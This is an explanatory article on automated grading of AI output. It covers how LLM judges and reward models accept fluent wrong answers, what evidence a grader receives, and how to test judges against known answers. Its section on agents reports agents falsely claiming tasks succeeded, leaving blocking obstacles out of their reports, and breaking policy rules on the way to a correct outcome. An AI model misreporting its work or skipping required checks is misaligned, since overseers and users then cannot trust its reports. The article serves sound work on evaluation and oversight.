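# When automated evaluation counts fluent answers as correct

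## What a grader can tell from a fluent answer

Automated evaluation uses software to score AI systems' output, with little or no human checking of individual answers. Developers use it to compare models, choose which version to release and steer training. The software that does the scoring, called the grader, is now often a language model, because language models are cheap to run and can produce comments on any kind of text. Such a grader often has only the answer and perhaps the question to work from, and a fluent answer can still be wrong.

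Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from the corpus of nearly 18,000 model-written texts that Niu, Wu and colleagues presented in *RAGTruth* (2024). In the question-answering part of the corpus, each model was told to answer an everyday question using only three retrieved passages. Two annotators independently marked whatever contradicted the passages or went beyond them. One question was about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The model replied that the cost could not be determined from the passages. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot and mentions figures as high as $500.

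Kumar and colleagues asked a language model acting as judge whether the reply contained an error. Without the passages, the judge reported no errors in three independent runs. When given the passages as well, it flagged the reply and cited the price range.

The judge received only the reply, which fits two situations. If the passages don't mention cost, declining to guess is right, but if they give a price, the reply is false. A judge that receives only the wording has to return the same verdict in both situations, so it will be wrong in one of them. A more capable model could do better only by using its background knowledge, which would help very little here because knowing what builders charge does not tell anyone what three particular passages said. Kumar and colleagues found that supplying the missing material improved error detection well beyond this example.

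### Questions, answers, grader, score

An evaluation pipeline has four parts: a set of questions, a system's answers, a grader, and a rule for combining the grader's verdicts into one number. Sometimes the grader can be an ordinary program that checks each answer against a reference, meaning a trusted answer, solution or test. For example, it can compare multiple-choice answers with an answer key or run code against tests. The score is then direct evidence of whether the answers are right (the ground truth).

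Most of what people ask of an assistant has no answer key. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) explain in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* that grading without references has grown because human-written references are expensive and because, for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, it is hard to say what the reference would be.

The most common substitute is the LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. In the usual arrangement, as Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) describe it in *No Free Labels*, a candidate model answers a fixed set of benchmark questions, and a separate judge model grades each answer, either alone ("single grading") or beside another candidate's answer ("pairwise grading"). They compare a judge without a reference answer to a student who could not answer an exam's questions and then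 grades it without an answer key.

A reward model also grades answers, but during training. Developers collect pairs of answers, record which answer people or other models preferred, and train a model to give the preferred one a higher score. They then use that score to train other models or to select among their outputs. Grading errors have a larger effect here than in a one-off test, because training pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

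Leaderboards rank models, usually from large numbers of pairwise choices by human voters or LLM judges. The ratings measure how models compare with each other. As Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a rating built from preferences does not show how often a model is right.

All of these produce a number that looks the same whether or not anything in the pipeline has compared an answer with the truth. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking several times and combining the results. Asking several times would not have helped with the second-floor question, because the judge was perfectly consistent.

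Psychologists have long said that a test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, points out that a high score on a test without construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

### Why graders lean on fluency

Fluency here means everything a reader can assess about an answer without knowing the truth, including clear wording, structure, length, formatting, a confident tone and the presence of citations. Correctness is separate from fluency, so a well-organised answer with five footnotes can still be wrong.

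Fluency probably carries some information, since people who understand a subject tend to write about it more clearly than people who do not. Essay examiners have long known something similar. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, note a natural link between how well someone writes under time pressure and how much they write, and automated scoring models often pick it up. A grader that relies on such clues will do better than chance on ordinary material, but only while the same ability produces both the good writing and the right answer. Language models weaken that link because they write fluently about things they have got wrong. Niu and colleagues' annotators found at least one contradictory or unsupported stretch in 43.1% of the corpus, although the 2023 models that produced it already wrote well. Current models probably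 make fewer such errors.

Some of a grader's approval could come from fluency alone. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simple predictors that use only surface form (length, punctuation, formatting and counts of hedging words). They tested these on public collections of paired answers, where each pair has a label for the better answer. The predictors matched the label 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The top figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chat questions.

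That result could arise because better answers also tend to be better laid out. It does not prove that the voters ignored content, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate a real preference for length from other explanations. But on RM-Bench, a benchmark that deliberately varies the style of both right and wrong answers, the predictors fell to 54.7%, close to guessing. This suggests that on the other collections, a grader could reach a respectable level of agreement while paying very little attention to what the answers say.

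Experiments that change an answer's surface features directly give stronger evidence that those features themselves sway graders. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM and human judges, and LLM judges favoured longer answers more than people did. Chen and colleagues deleted hedges from scientific claims and kept the cases where human annotators confirmed that the claim now went further than its evidence. On average, seven LLM judges changed their verdict in only 21% of those cases.

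### How accepted errors turn into a wrong ranking

A grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

The pass rate, the number a pipeline normally reports, follows from these and from the model's real accuracy. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong. Correct answers make up a share of the total equal to the accuracy, and the grader accepts a fraction TPR of them. Wrong answers make up the rest, and the grader accepts a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives:

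pass rate = accuracy × TPR + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same identity in medical-testing terms, calling TPR "sensitivity" and one minus FPR "specificity".

Suppose two models each answer 2,000 questions. Model A is right 50% of the time. Model B is right 45% of the time, but its writing is more polished, so the grader accepts more of its wrong answers. The grader accepts 95% of correct answers from either model.

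| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 1,000 | 900 |
| Correct answers accepted (TPR 0.95) | 950 | 855 |
| Wrong answers | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 400 | 660 |
| Pass rate | 67.5% | about 75.8% |
| Pass rate minus accuracy | 17.5 points | about 30.8 points |

The grader scores the worse model, B, eight points higher. The last row shows the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers the grader accepts minus the share that are correct. The gap is positive for both models and larger for B.

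A high FPR alone does not reverse the ranking. If the grader applied an FPR of 0.40 to both models, B would pass 64.75% of the time and A would stay ahead, although its true lead of 5 points would shrink to 2.75. Errors that affect every model equally shrink the differences between them but keep the order, provided the TPR exceeds the FPR. The ranking reverses when the grader is sufficiently more lenient with the weaker model, and the required difference is small. In this example, B overtakes A once B's FPR passes 0.45 while A's stays at 0.40.

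Raw pass rates also overstate the accuracy of weak models especially, because weak models give the grader more wrong answers to accept. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones. It overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it for any model above that. A judge that accepts every answer gives every model a score of 100%.

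Measured error rates can be at least as bad as those in the table. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts the FPR above 0.75. This is hard to see from overall agreement with the human labels, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a TPR of 0.96 and an FPR of 0.75 would agree with the labels about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would agree 92.5% of the time. The exact rates should not be applied to other settings, because they come from a single task that is hard to judge.

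Reversed rankings happen in practice too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used multiple-choice questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge received the question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On biology, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8% correctly. The judge, Mistral Large, marked 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's as correct. A second judge also ranked Qwen above Gemma.

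The cause was mostly a difference in TPR, unlike in the worked example. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its FPR was high for both. Someone who looks only for accepted errors would miss this difference. The engineering results were closer to the example, with the same judge having an FPR of 0.36 on Gemma's answers and 0.20 on Qwen's. Gemma's true lead of about one point appeared as nine. Fiedler's figures do not establish whether polish explains the difference in FPR. A single model's score can also be far too high. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers, but only 33% were correct.

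### Essay scoring and translation

This problem predates the use of language models as judges. In the 2010s, the writing researcher Les Perelman and three collaborators tested the machines that score student essays by building a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. A typical sentence is "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" As Perelman recounts in *BABEL Generator*, they submitted its output to a practice site for the Graduate Record Examination, where e-rater, a program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), scored it. Of the 38 essays that Perelman lists with scores, all received at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. The automatic comments praised their "clear and insightful position".

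Cahill and colleagues at ETS then ran the test themselves. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They explain that e-rater measures features that usually accompany good writing, such as few grammatical errors, varied sentences and sophisticated vocabulary, and adds them up in a linear formula. The essays had these features even though they were nonsense. In high-stakes exams, a human rater would also have read each essay, and a large disagreement with e-rater would have sent it to further readers, which limited the damage in real use.

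As a remedy, Cahill and colleagues trained a detector that made no errors in separating BABEL essays from genuine ones in their test set, and it flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 real exam essays. But it worked by recognising unusual features of BABEL's writing, especially its rare, long words, so it gave e-rater no way to check whether an essay made sense. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to catch.

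*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) examines metrics that score a translation or summary without a human-written version to compare it with. These metrics receive the original text, so they have more to work with than the judge in the second-floor case, but they can still score a wrong translation above a correct one. One German sentence says that a man is not ill but has a mighty *Kater*, which can mean "tomcat" or "hangover". Prism-src, a metric on which higher scores are better, gave −0.4 to a translation in which the man "has only one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct human translation.

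Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, given the original text. Deutsch and colleagues argue that using any reference-free metric of this kind amounts to grading one generating model with another. The highest scores go to the output the metric's own model would have produced, including its mistakes, and good human writing can score lower because it is different. On German-to-English translation, Prism-src scored all but one of the competing systems above the human reference. The bias was weaker in COMET-QE, a metric trained on human ratings. They recommend using reference-free metrics to study how a model behaves, but not to measure progress on a task, where everyone is trying to get the highest score they can.

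## Tracing what evidence reaches the grader

The e-rater program scored BABEL essays from their text alone, and the judge in the second-floor case had only the model's reply. Anyone building or auditing a pipeline can list what the grader received for each score and find gaps like these before measuring anything.

To trace the evidence for a given item, an evaluator needs the exact text that reached the grader after the software filled in the template and cut whatever was too long. A general description of the pipeline is not enough. Kumar and colleagues note that a general-purpose judge usually receives the user's request and the model's reply, and that some setups add a rubric or a reference. Standard templates have no place for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the policy the model had to follow or the tools it called. For example, a judge that never receives a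 shop's refund policy cannot detect that a polite reply promises a refund against that policy.

The first row below covers a grader that receives only the answer. The other rows show what each further input adds.

| Grader receives | Errors it can reveal | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Self-contradiction, slips in visible working, claims that conflict with common knowledge | Anything that depends on what the user asked or what a document said |
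| The question and all instructions | Answers to a different question, missed requirements | False statements that fit the question |
| The source | Contradictions of the source, unsupported additions, important omissions | Mistakes in the source itself |
| A reference | A wrong result, where only one result is right | Bad reasoning behind a right result, mistakes in the reference |
| The result of running the output | Crashes, failed tests | Faults that the tests do not cover |
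| The state of the system afterwards | Actions that never happened, changes to the wrong record | Forbidden steps on the way to the right state |

These are the errors a grader could catch, and a real one will catch fewer. You can fill in the last column for a particular pipeline by taking an error that matters and looking for two situations where the grader would receive exactly the same input, but the answer is right in one and wrong in the other. If such a pair exists, the pipeline needs another input, because a better grader will not fix the problem.

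### Why the input sets a limit

Kumar and colleagues state the condition formally, adapting a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Let *w* stand for everything an answer was supposed to respect, and let *a*(*y*, *w*) record whether answer *y* is acceptable given *w*. Let *h*(*w*) be the part of *w* that reaches the grader. Then *h* is adequate if, for any answer *y* and any two situations *w*₁ and *w*₂,

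*a*(*y*, *w*₁) = *a*(*y*, *w*₂) whenever *h*(*w*₁) = *h*(*w*₂).

Two situations should give the grader the same input only if each answer deserves the same verdict in both. The second-floor case fails this condition because none of the passages reached the grader.

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why no amount of work by the grader makes up for this. Write *C* for whether the answer is correct, *X* for the grader's input and *V* for its verdict. If the verdict depends on the facts of the case only through the input, then

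I(*C*; *V*) ≤ I(*C*; *X*),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The verdict can't carry more information about correctness than the input did. Longer reasoning, repeated votes and a larger model are all ways of processing *X*, so none of them can raise the limit.

Suppose 100 replies all read "the cost cannot be determined from the passages", and 70 of them are right. A grader that sees only this wording does best by accepting them all. It will be right 70 times out of 100, with a false positive rate of 1. Rejecting 30 at random would give only about 58 correct verdicts on average.

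The inequality does not determine how much information an input contains, and wording alone often carries some. Kumar and colleagues did not estimate information quantities in their experiments, so their results are consistent with the argument but do not measure the limit.

An obvious objection is that a language model learns facts in training. A judge can reject the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia without being given a source. The inequality assumes that the verdict depends on the facts only through the input, and in such cases that assumption fails.

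In such cases, I(*C*; *V*) can exceed I(*C*; *X*), so the strict limit holds only for facts that training could not have supplied, such as the contents of three retrieved passages, a company's private policy, or a customer's booking after an agent has edited it. How much a judge knows about public facts is an empirical question.

Kumar and colleagues tested two models on 500 questions from HaluEval, with and without the supporting facts that the dataset provides for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% correctly from its own knowledge and 94.8% with the facts. Llama 3.1 8B went from 31.6% to 92.6%. Stronger models presumably know more, but for these two, knowledge from training was enough to answer fewer than half of the questions.

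A judge's own knowledge can also make its grading less accurate. On HaluEval, a judge that received only the answer flagged 20% of the correct answers as wrong. It flagged 54% when it also received the question and 15% when it had the supporting facts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompted the judge to produce its own answer and use it as a faulty reference. They could not confirm this because the prompts also differed in wording.

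### Changing only what the judge receives

The main experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tests the argument directly. Kumar and colleagues had three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each assess the same items twice, once with the source attached and once without it. The prompt and scoring stayed the same. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

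One test used 300 answers from RAGTruth, the corpus behind the second-floor example. Human annotators had marked errors in 250 of these answers. The judges had to quote the faulty text, and the corpus's own scoring method compared their quotations with the annotators' marks to produce an F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the marked text and flags little else. The other test used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, where people have labelled whether a document supports each claim. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims left alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

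| Range across the three judges | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, F1 | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| RAGTruth, share of text flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

On RAGTruth, the strongest judge scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336. On LLM-AggreFact, the three judges scored within 0.022 of each other without the document, so using a better judge made almost no difference. Three judges are too few to show that no model could do better.

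The LLM-AggreFact figures can be converted into the TPR and FPR, the rates that matter for a pass rate. Kumar and colleagues report that giving judges the document cut the share of correct claims they wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%, so the TPR rose from 0.57 to 0.85. Together with the balanced accuracies, this implies that the FPR fell from a little over 0.4 to a little under 0.3. Even with the document, the judges still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong claims.

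A judge without the source can be too strict rather than too lenient. On a set of news summaries, a judge without the article flagged 93% of the wrong sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones but missed slightly more errors. The prompt listed kinds of defects to look for, and a complaint counted if it appeared in any of three runs, which probably encouraged over-flagging. A judge that only has to give a score out of ten may be too lenient.

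Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, each before the runs it concerned. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 49 did not. Every attempt to predict results for individual items from an information-theoretic quantity failed or found nothing. The team kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot check when they were written.

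The broad contrast between judges with and without the source held up much better, across several datasets and all three judges, and it needs the least theory. However, one version of it, the share of marked errors found in RAGTruth, depends on how complaints are matched to those errors. When a small language model did the matching, providing the source raised the share from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the share fell from 95% to 92%. The results in the table don't depend on the matching method because they use the datasets' own labels or scoring.

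Attaching a source helps little if the judge cannot use it. Adding the source raised balanced accuracy on long-document summaries only from 0.689 to 0.700, and it made error detection 7 to 11 points worse on some translations out of English. Attaching the wrong source is worse. When Kumar and colleagues swapped in another item's passages, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 with the right passages. An audit should therefore check that the grader received the right document for each answer, because a retrieval bug can easily prevent this.

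The judge may not need the whole document. In one test, it received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, and found 98% as many errors as it did with the full document. False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

### When an agent reports its own success

Listing the evidence a grader receives matters even more for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as browsers, files and databases. The grader must now judge a change in the world, and the agent's final message is only a claim about that change. A report-based grader reads the claim, often with a transcript of the agent's steps, while a state-based grader inspects the system after the agent has finished.

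An agent's report of what it did can differ badly from the actual state of the system. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a server. One researcher emailed an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After some back and forth, it reset its email setup and announced "Email account RESET completed", without reliably checking that the secret was gone. It had also lost access to its mail. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished tasks when the underlying system showed otherwise. These are case studies, so they don't provide a failure rate.

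A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two of the company's tests, the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A grader that reads only the final report can't detect them, because the report looks the same as one from a run without obstacles.

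In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the final state of a database. In the 1,730 failed runs, agents ended by falsely claiming success in 45% of the airline failures and 48% of the retail ones. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

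The rate was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. That may have discouraged false claims, but Advani warns that the domains differ in other ways too. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of failures. That figure comes from older models and includes only runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work.

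### How often transcript judges pass failed runs

Published figures on this use different denominators and are easy to misread. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared 12 LLM judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

The FPR is instead the share of failed runs that a judge accepts. The best judge had a precision of 69.8% and accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. Those numbers imply an FPR of about 0.15 if 30% of all runs succeed, and 0.36 if half do. *StructAgent* (2026) reports a "false positive" figure of 4.7% for another web judge, but it divides the 7 wrongly accepted runs by all 150 runs, including the successful ones.

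*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 human-labelled runs by phone agents. The best judge agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. The judges passed roughly 9% to 32% of failed runs, depending on the judge and the family of agent.

Advani looked only at the harder problem of telling false claims of success from real success, and the results were far worse. When humans could review 10% of runs, the best judge flagged 13% of the false successes for review.

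Judges often accept the agent's account. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

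In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) withheld the agent's closing message from WebJudge, their judge for web agents, partly because these messages often contained false statements. WebJudge agreed with human labels 83.6% of the time using GPT-4o and 85.7% using o4-mini. The older WebVoyager judge, which reads the message, agreed 73.9% and 78.7% of the time with the same models. Xue and colleagues attribute much of the difference to false claims in the messages. But WebJudge also receives a list of the agent's actions and selects the most relevant screenshots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the message.

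Advani ran a cleaner test by deleting only the closing message from the transcript. Judges were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. Four of the five judges improved, but the best rose only from 0.576 to 0.640. With the whole transcript and the benchmark's full task specification, that judge scored 0.632.

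The transcripts contained usable clues that the judges missed, so missing information alone does not explain these low scores. Advani also trained simple classifiers on word patterns in the transcripts, and they reached about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. However, the classifiers had labelled examples to learn from, and they dropped below 0.70 when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. They had learned which wording tends to accompany failure in one setting rather than how to check whether a refund went through.

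### Grading the final state

Checking the refund itself means looking in the database. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that the original tau-bench does this for its customer-service tasks. After each conversation, a program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the final database and compares it with the hash of the correct one. The agent passes only if the two hashes match, however confident its last message was.

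However, someone has to specify the correct outcome for every task, and the specification can be too narrow. The web benchmarks that Lù and colleagues studied use rules that check, for example, the final page, its address or the text of an answer. These rules had a precision of 83.8%, higher than any of the 12 judges, but they passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. One rule, written for the answer "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the park correctly. On the same runs, a later version of Xue and colleagues' judge, using o4-mini, had a precision of 82.0%, but it also rejected many successful ones.

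Either kind of error can change a ranking. On the WebArena tasks, Lù and colleagues' experts found that an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one based on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. The rules undercounted both agents' successes, at 25.6% and 29.5%, and a GPT-4o judge overcounted them, at 50.0% and 52.6%. Both automatic methods ranked the weaker agent first.

Even a perfect check of the final state doesn't show how the agent got there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas, in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), looked for runs that ended in the right state after the agent had broken a rule, for example by skipping a required policy check. Counting these as failures cut GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's from 68% to 16%. An LLM judge identified the violations, and the team's manual review of 131 such cases confirmed 92% to 95% of its findings. *Catching One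 in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions, adds that a database check catches failures an LLM judge misses but cannot show where the agent's behaviour went wrong. A pipeline needs both the final state and the transcript to score outcome and conduct.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that benchmark checkers inspect the final state of their environments with access rights that a deployed system may lack. It recommends giving the judge evidence that the agent did not use, because if both rely on the same outdated document, they will agree and both be wrong. For a refund, that could mean running a new query on the payment system after the conversation ends.

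Screenshots are a weaker substitute, but they come from the device rather than the agent. When Wang and colleagues gave their judge 48 screenshots from across a run instead of only the last one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

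## Testing an LLM judge on answers known to be right or wrong

For most questions people ask an assistant, there is no database to inspect afterwards. The pipeline has only the question and the answer, so the LLM judge has to rely on facts it learned in training. An evaluator can measure how well a judge does this by giving it answers known to be right or wrong and counting its mistakes.

### Running the test

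1. Collect questions like those the pipeline will face, with several models' answers to each. Have experts or a program establish which answers are right.
2. Run the judge on every answer without a reference, using the pipeline's own prompt and settings. Do this several times.
3. Compute the TPR and the FPR separately for each model whose answers the judge grades.
4. Put the same questions to the judge as if it were a candidate. Compute both rates again, once for the questions it answered correctly and once for the rest.
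5. Rewrite some answers so that their style changes but their correctness does not, and count the verdicts that change.

Labelling the answers is the most expensive part of the test. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) avoids human labels by starting with a high-quality answer and deliberately degrading it, so the better version is known in advance. This is cheap, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own, in which case the test will understate the judge's false positive rate. Human-labelled answers from real models are safer where the budget allows.

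The test set needs plenty of wrong answers, because only they help estimate the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it marks correct. If the true rate is 30%, an estimate from 100 wrong answers will usually land within 9 percentage points of it. With 25 wrong answers, the margin doubles to 18 points.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, gives the counts for a worked example. The judge and the human raters both accepted 61.2% of GPT-4o's answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge wrongly rejected another 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. So:

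TPR = 61.2 / (61.2 + 10.8) = 0.85

FPR = 0.9 / (0.9 + 27.1) = 0.03

This judge is strict. It sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but short on detail, and its pass rate of 62.1% was almost ten points below the true accuracy of 72%. It agreed with the humans 88.3% of the time. If its numbers of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers were swapped, the agreement rate would be the same but the FPR would be 0.39, so agreement alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

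Many pipelines ask the judge for a rating instead of a verdict, so the false positive rate depends on the evaluator's pass mark. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave the rejected answers an average score between 7 and 8, so a pass mark of 7 would probably let most of them through. It is better to ask for a right-or-wrong verdict, or to choose the pass mark using the labelled answers.

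Repeated runs matter because some judges change their judgments from one run to the next. In the same experiment, with some sampling randomness, the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. Verdicts can be steadier than this, depending on the model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% to 0.24% of its verdicts between identical runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

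An LLM judge can be consistent and still judge badly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

*No Free Labels* gives the reason for splitting the results by whether the judge can solve the question. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with full answers, which took about an hour each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease that began in April 2023 affects a company's accounts for that year. The payments are $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000. The correct expense is $7,875, which is nine months' share of the total spread evenly over the two years. A wrong answer that reported only the $3,000 already paid could read just as well.

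Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the benchmark's own answers, bringing the total to 200. They collected responses to every question from six models, 1,200 in all. Three people marked each response, and a response with any part wrong counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, and each judge's verdict was the majority result of five runs.

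They measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans each said "correct" as often as they do, but independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. A judge that approved all the programming feedback in Jain and colleagues' data would agree with the labels 92.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

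These are the kappas for single grading in the April 2026 revision of the paper:

| Judge | Solved questions, no reference | Solved questions, human reference | Unsolved questions, no reference | Unsolved questions, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
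| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, the agreement between its judgments and the experts' was 0.16 (±0.14), barely better than chance. With a human-written reference, agreement on the same questions rose to 0.81. The other judges improved in the same way.

Comparing kappa between solved and unsolved questions takes some care, because kappa also depends on the share of answers that are right, which is probably higher on questions the judge can solve. Comparing kappa with and without a reference answer avoids this problem, because the questions and answers are the same in both cases.

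Krumdick and colleagues also tried an obvious fix, which is to have the judge solve the question first and then grade against its own solution. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, this raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could solve but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the ones it couldn't. A judge with a wrong solution may accept answers that share its mistake and reject the ones that don't, which would explain the drop.

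A bigger judge was also a poor substitute for a reference. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more closely when it had a human reference than GPT-4o did without one, though a reference only helps if it is correct.

All five judges date from 2024, and current models would probably solve many of these questions. But judges will probably still face questions they can't solve, because people tend to write harder questions to test stronger models.

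Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested judges in three languages for *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then added a reference answer to its prompt. Without the reference, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. Adding it reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that is the most extreme result, not a typical rate. A reversal doesn't prove that the new verdict is better, since a judge might defer to whatever reference it receives. But where human annotations were available, the changes generally agreed with them.

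### How an average hides the failure

Suppose a judge can solve 85% of the questions in a test. It gives the right verdict on 95% of the answers to those questions and on 30% of the answers to the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.85.

Most people would accept a judge that is right 85% of the time. Suppose someone uses it to compare two strong models on 100 questions. Both models answer the 85 easier questions correctly. Of the 15 harder ones, model A gets 10 right and model B gets 5, so their true scores are 95% and 90%.

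The judge accepts about 81 of each model's answers to the easier questions, so these don't affect the ranking. On the harder questions, it accepts 30% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Model A gives 10 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it gains 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 accepted answers. Model B gives 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so it gains 1.5 + 7 = 8.5. The judge therefore puts B two points ahead, even though A answers more of the harder questions correctly.

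A figure of 30% is worse than guessing, and a judge would score that low only if it shared mistakes with the models it grades. A judge that guessed on the harder questions would score the two models as equal, which is less misleading but still hides a real difference of five points. In both cases, the easier questions raise the judge's accuracy without helping it tell the models apart. As models improve, the comparison depends more on the questions where the judge is weakest.

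An evaluator who has separated the questions the judge solved from those it didn't can report the false positive rate on the unsolved questions next to the overall rate. If the judge fails to solve a large share of the questions, or if its false positive rate on the unsolved ones is high, the pipeline needs reference answers or human graders for those topics.

### Changing the style and keeping the answer

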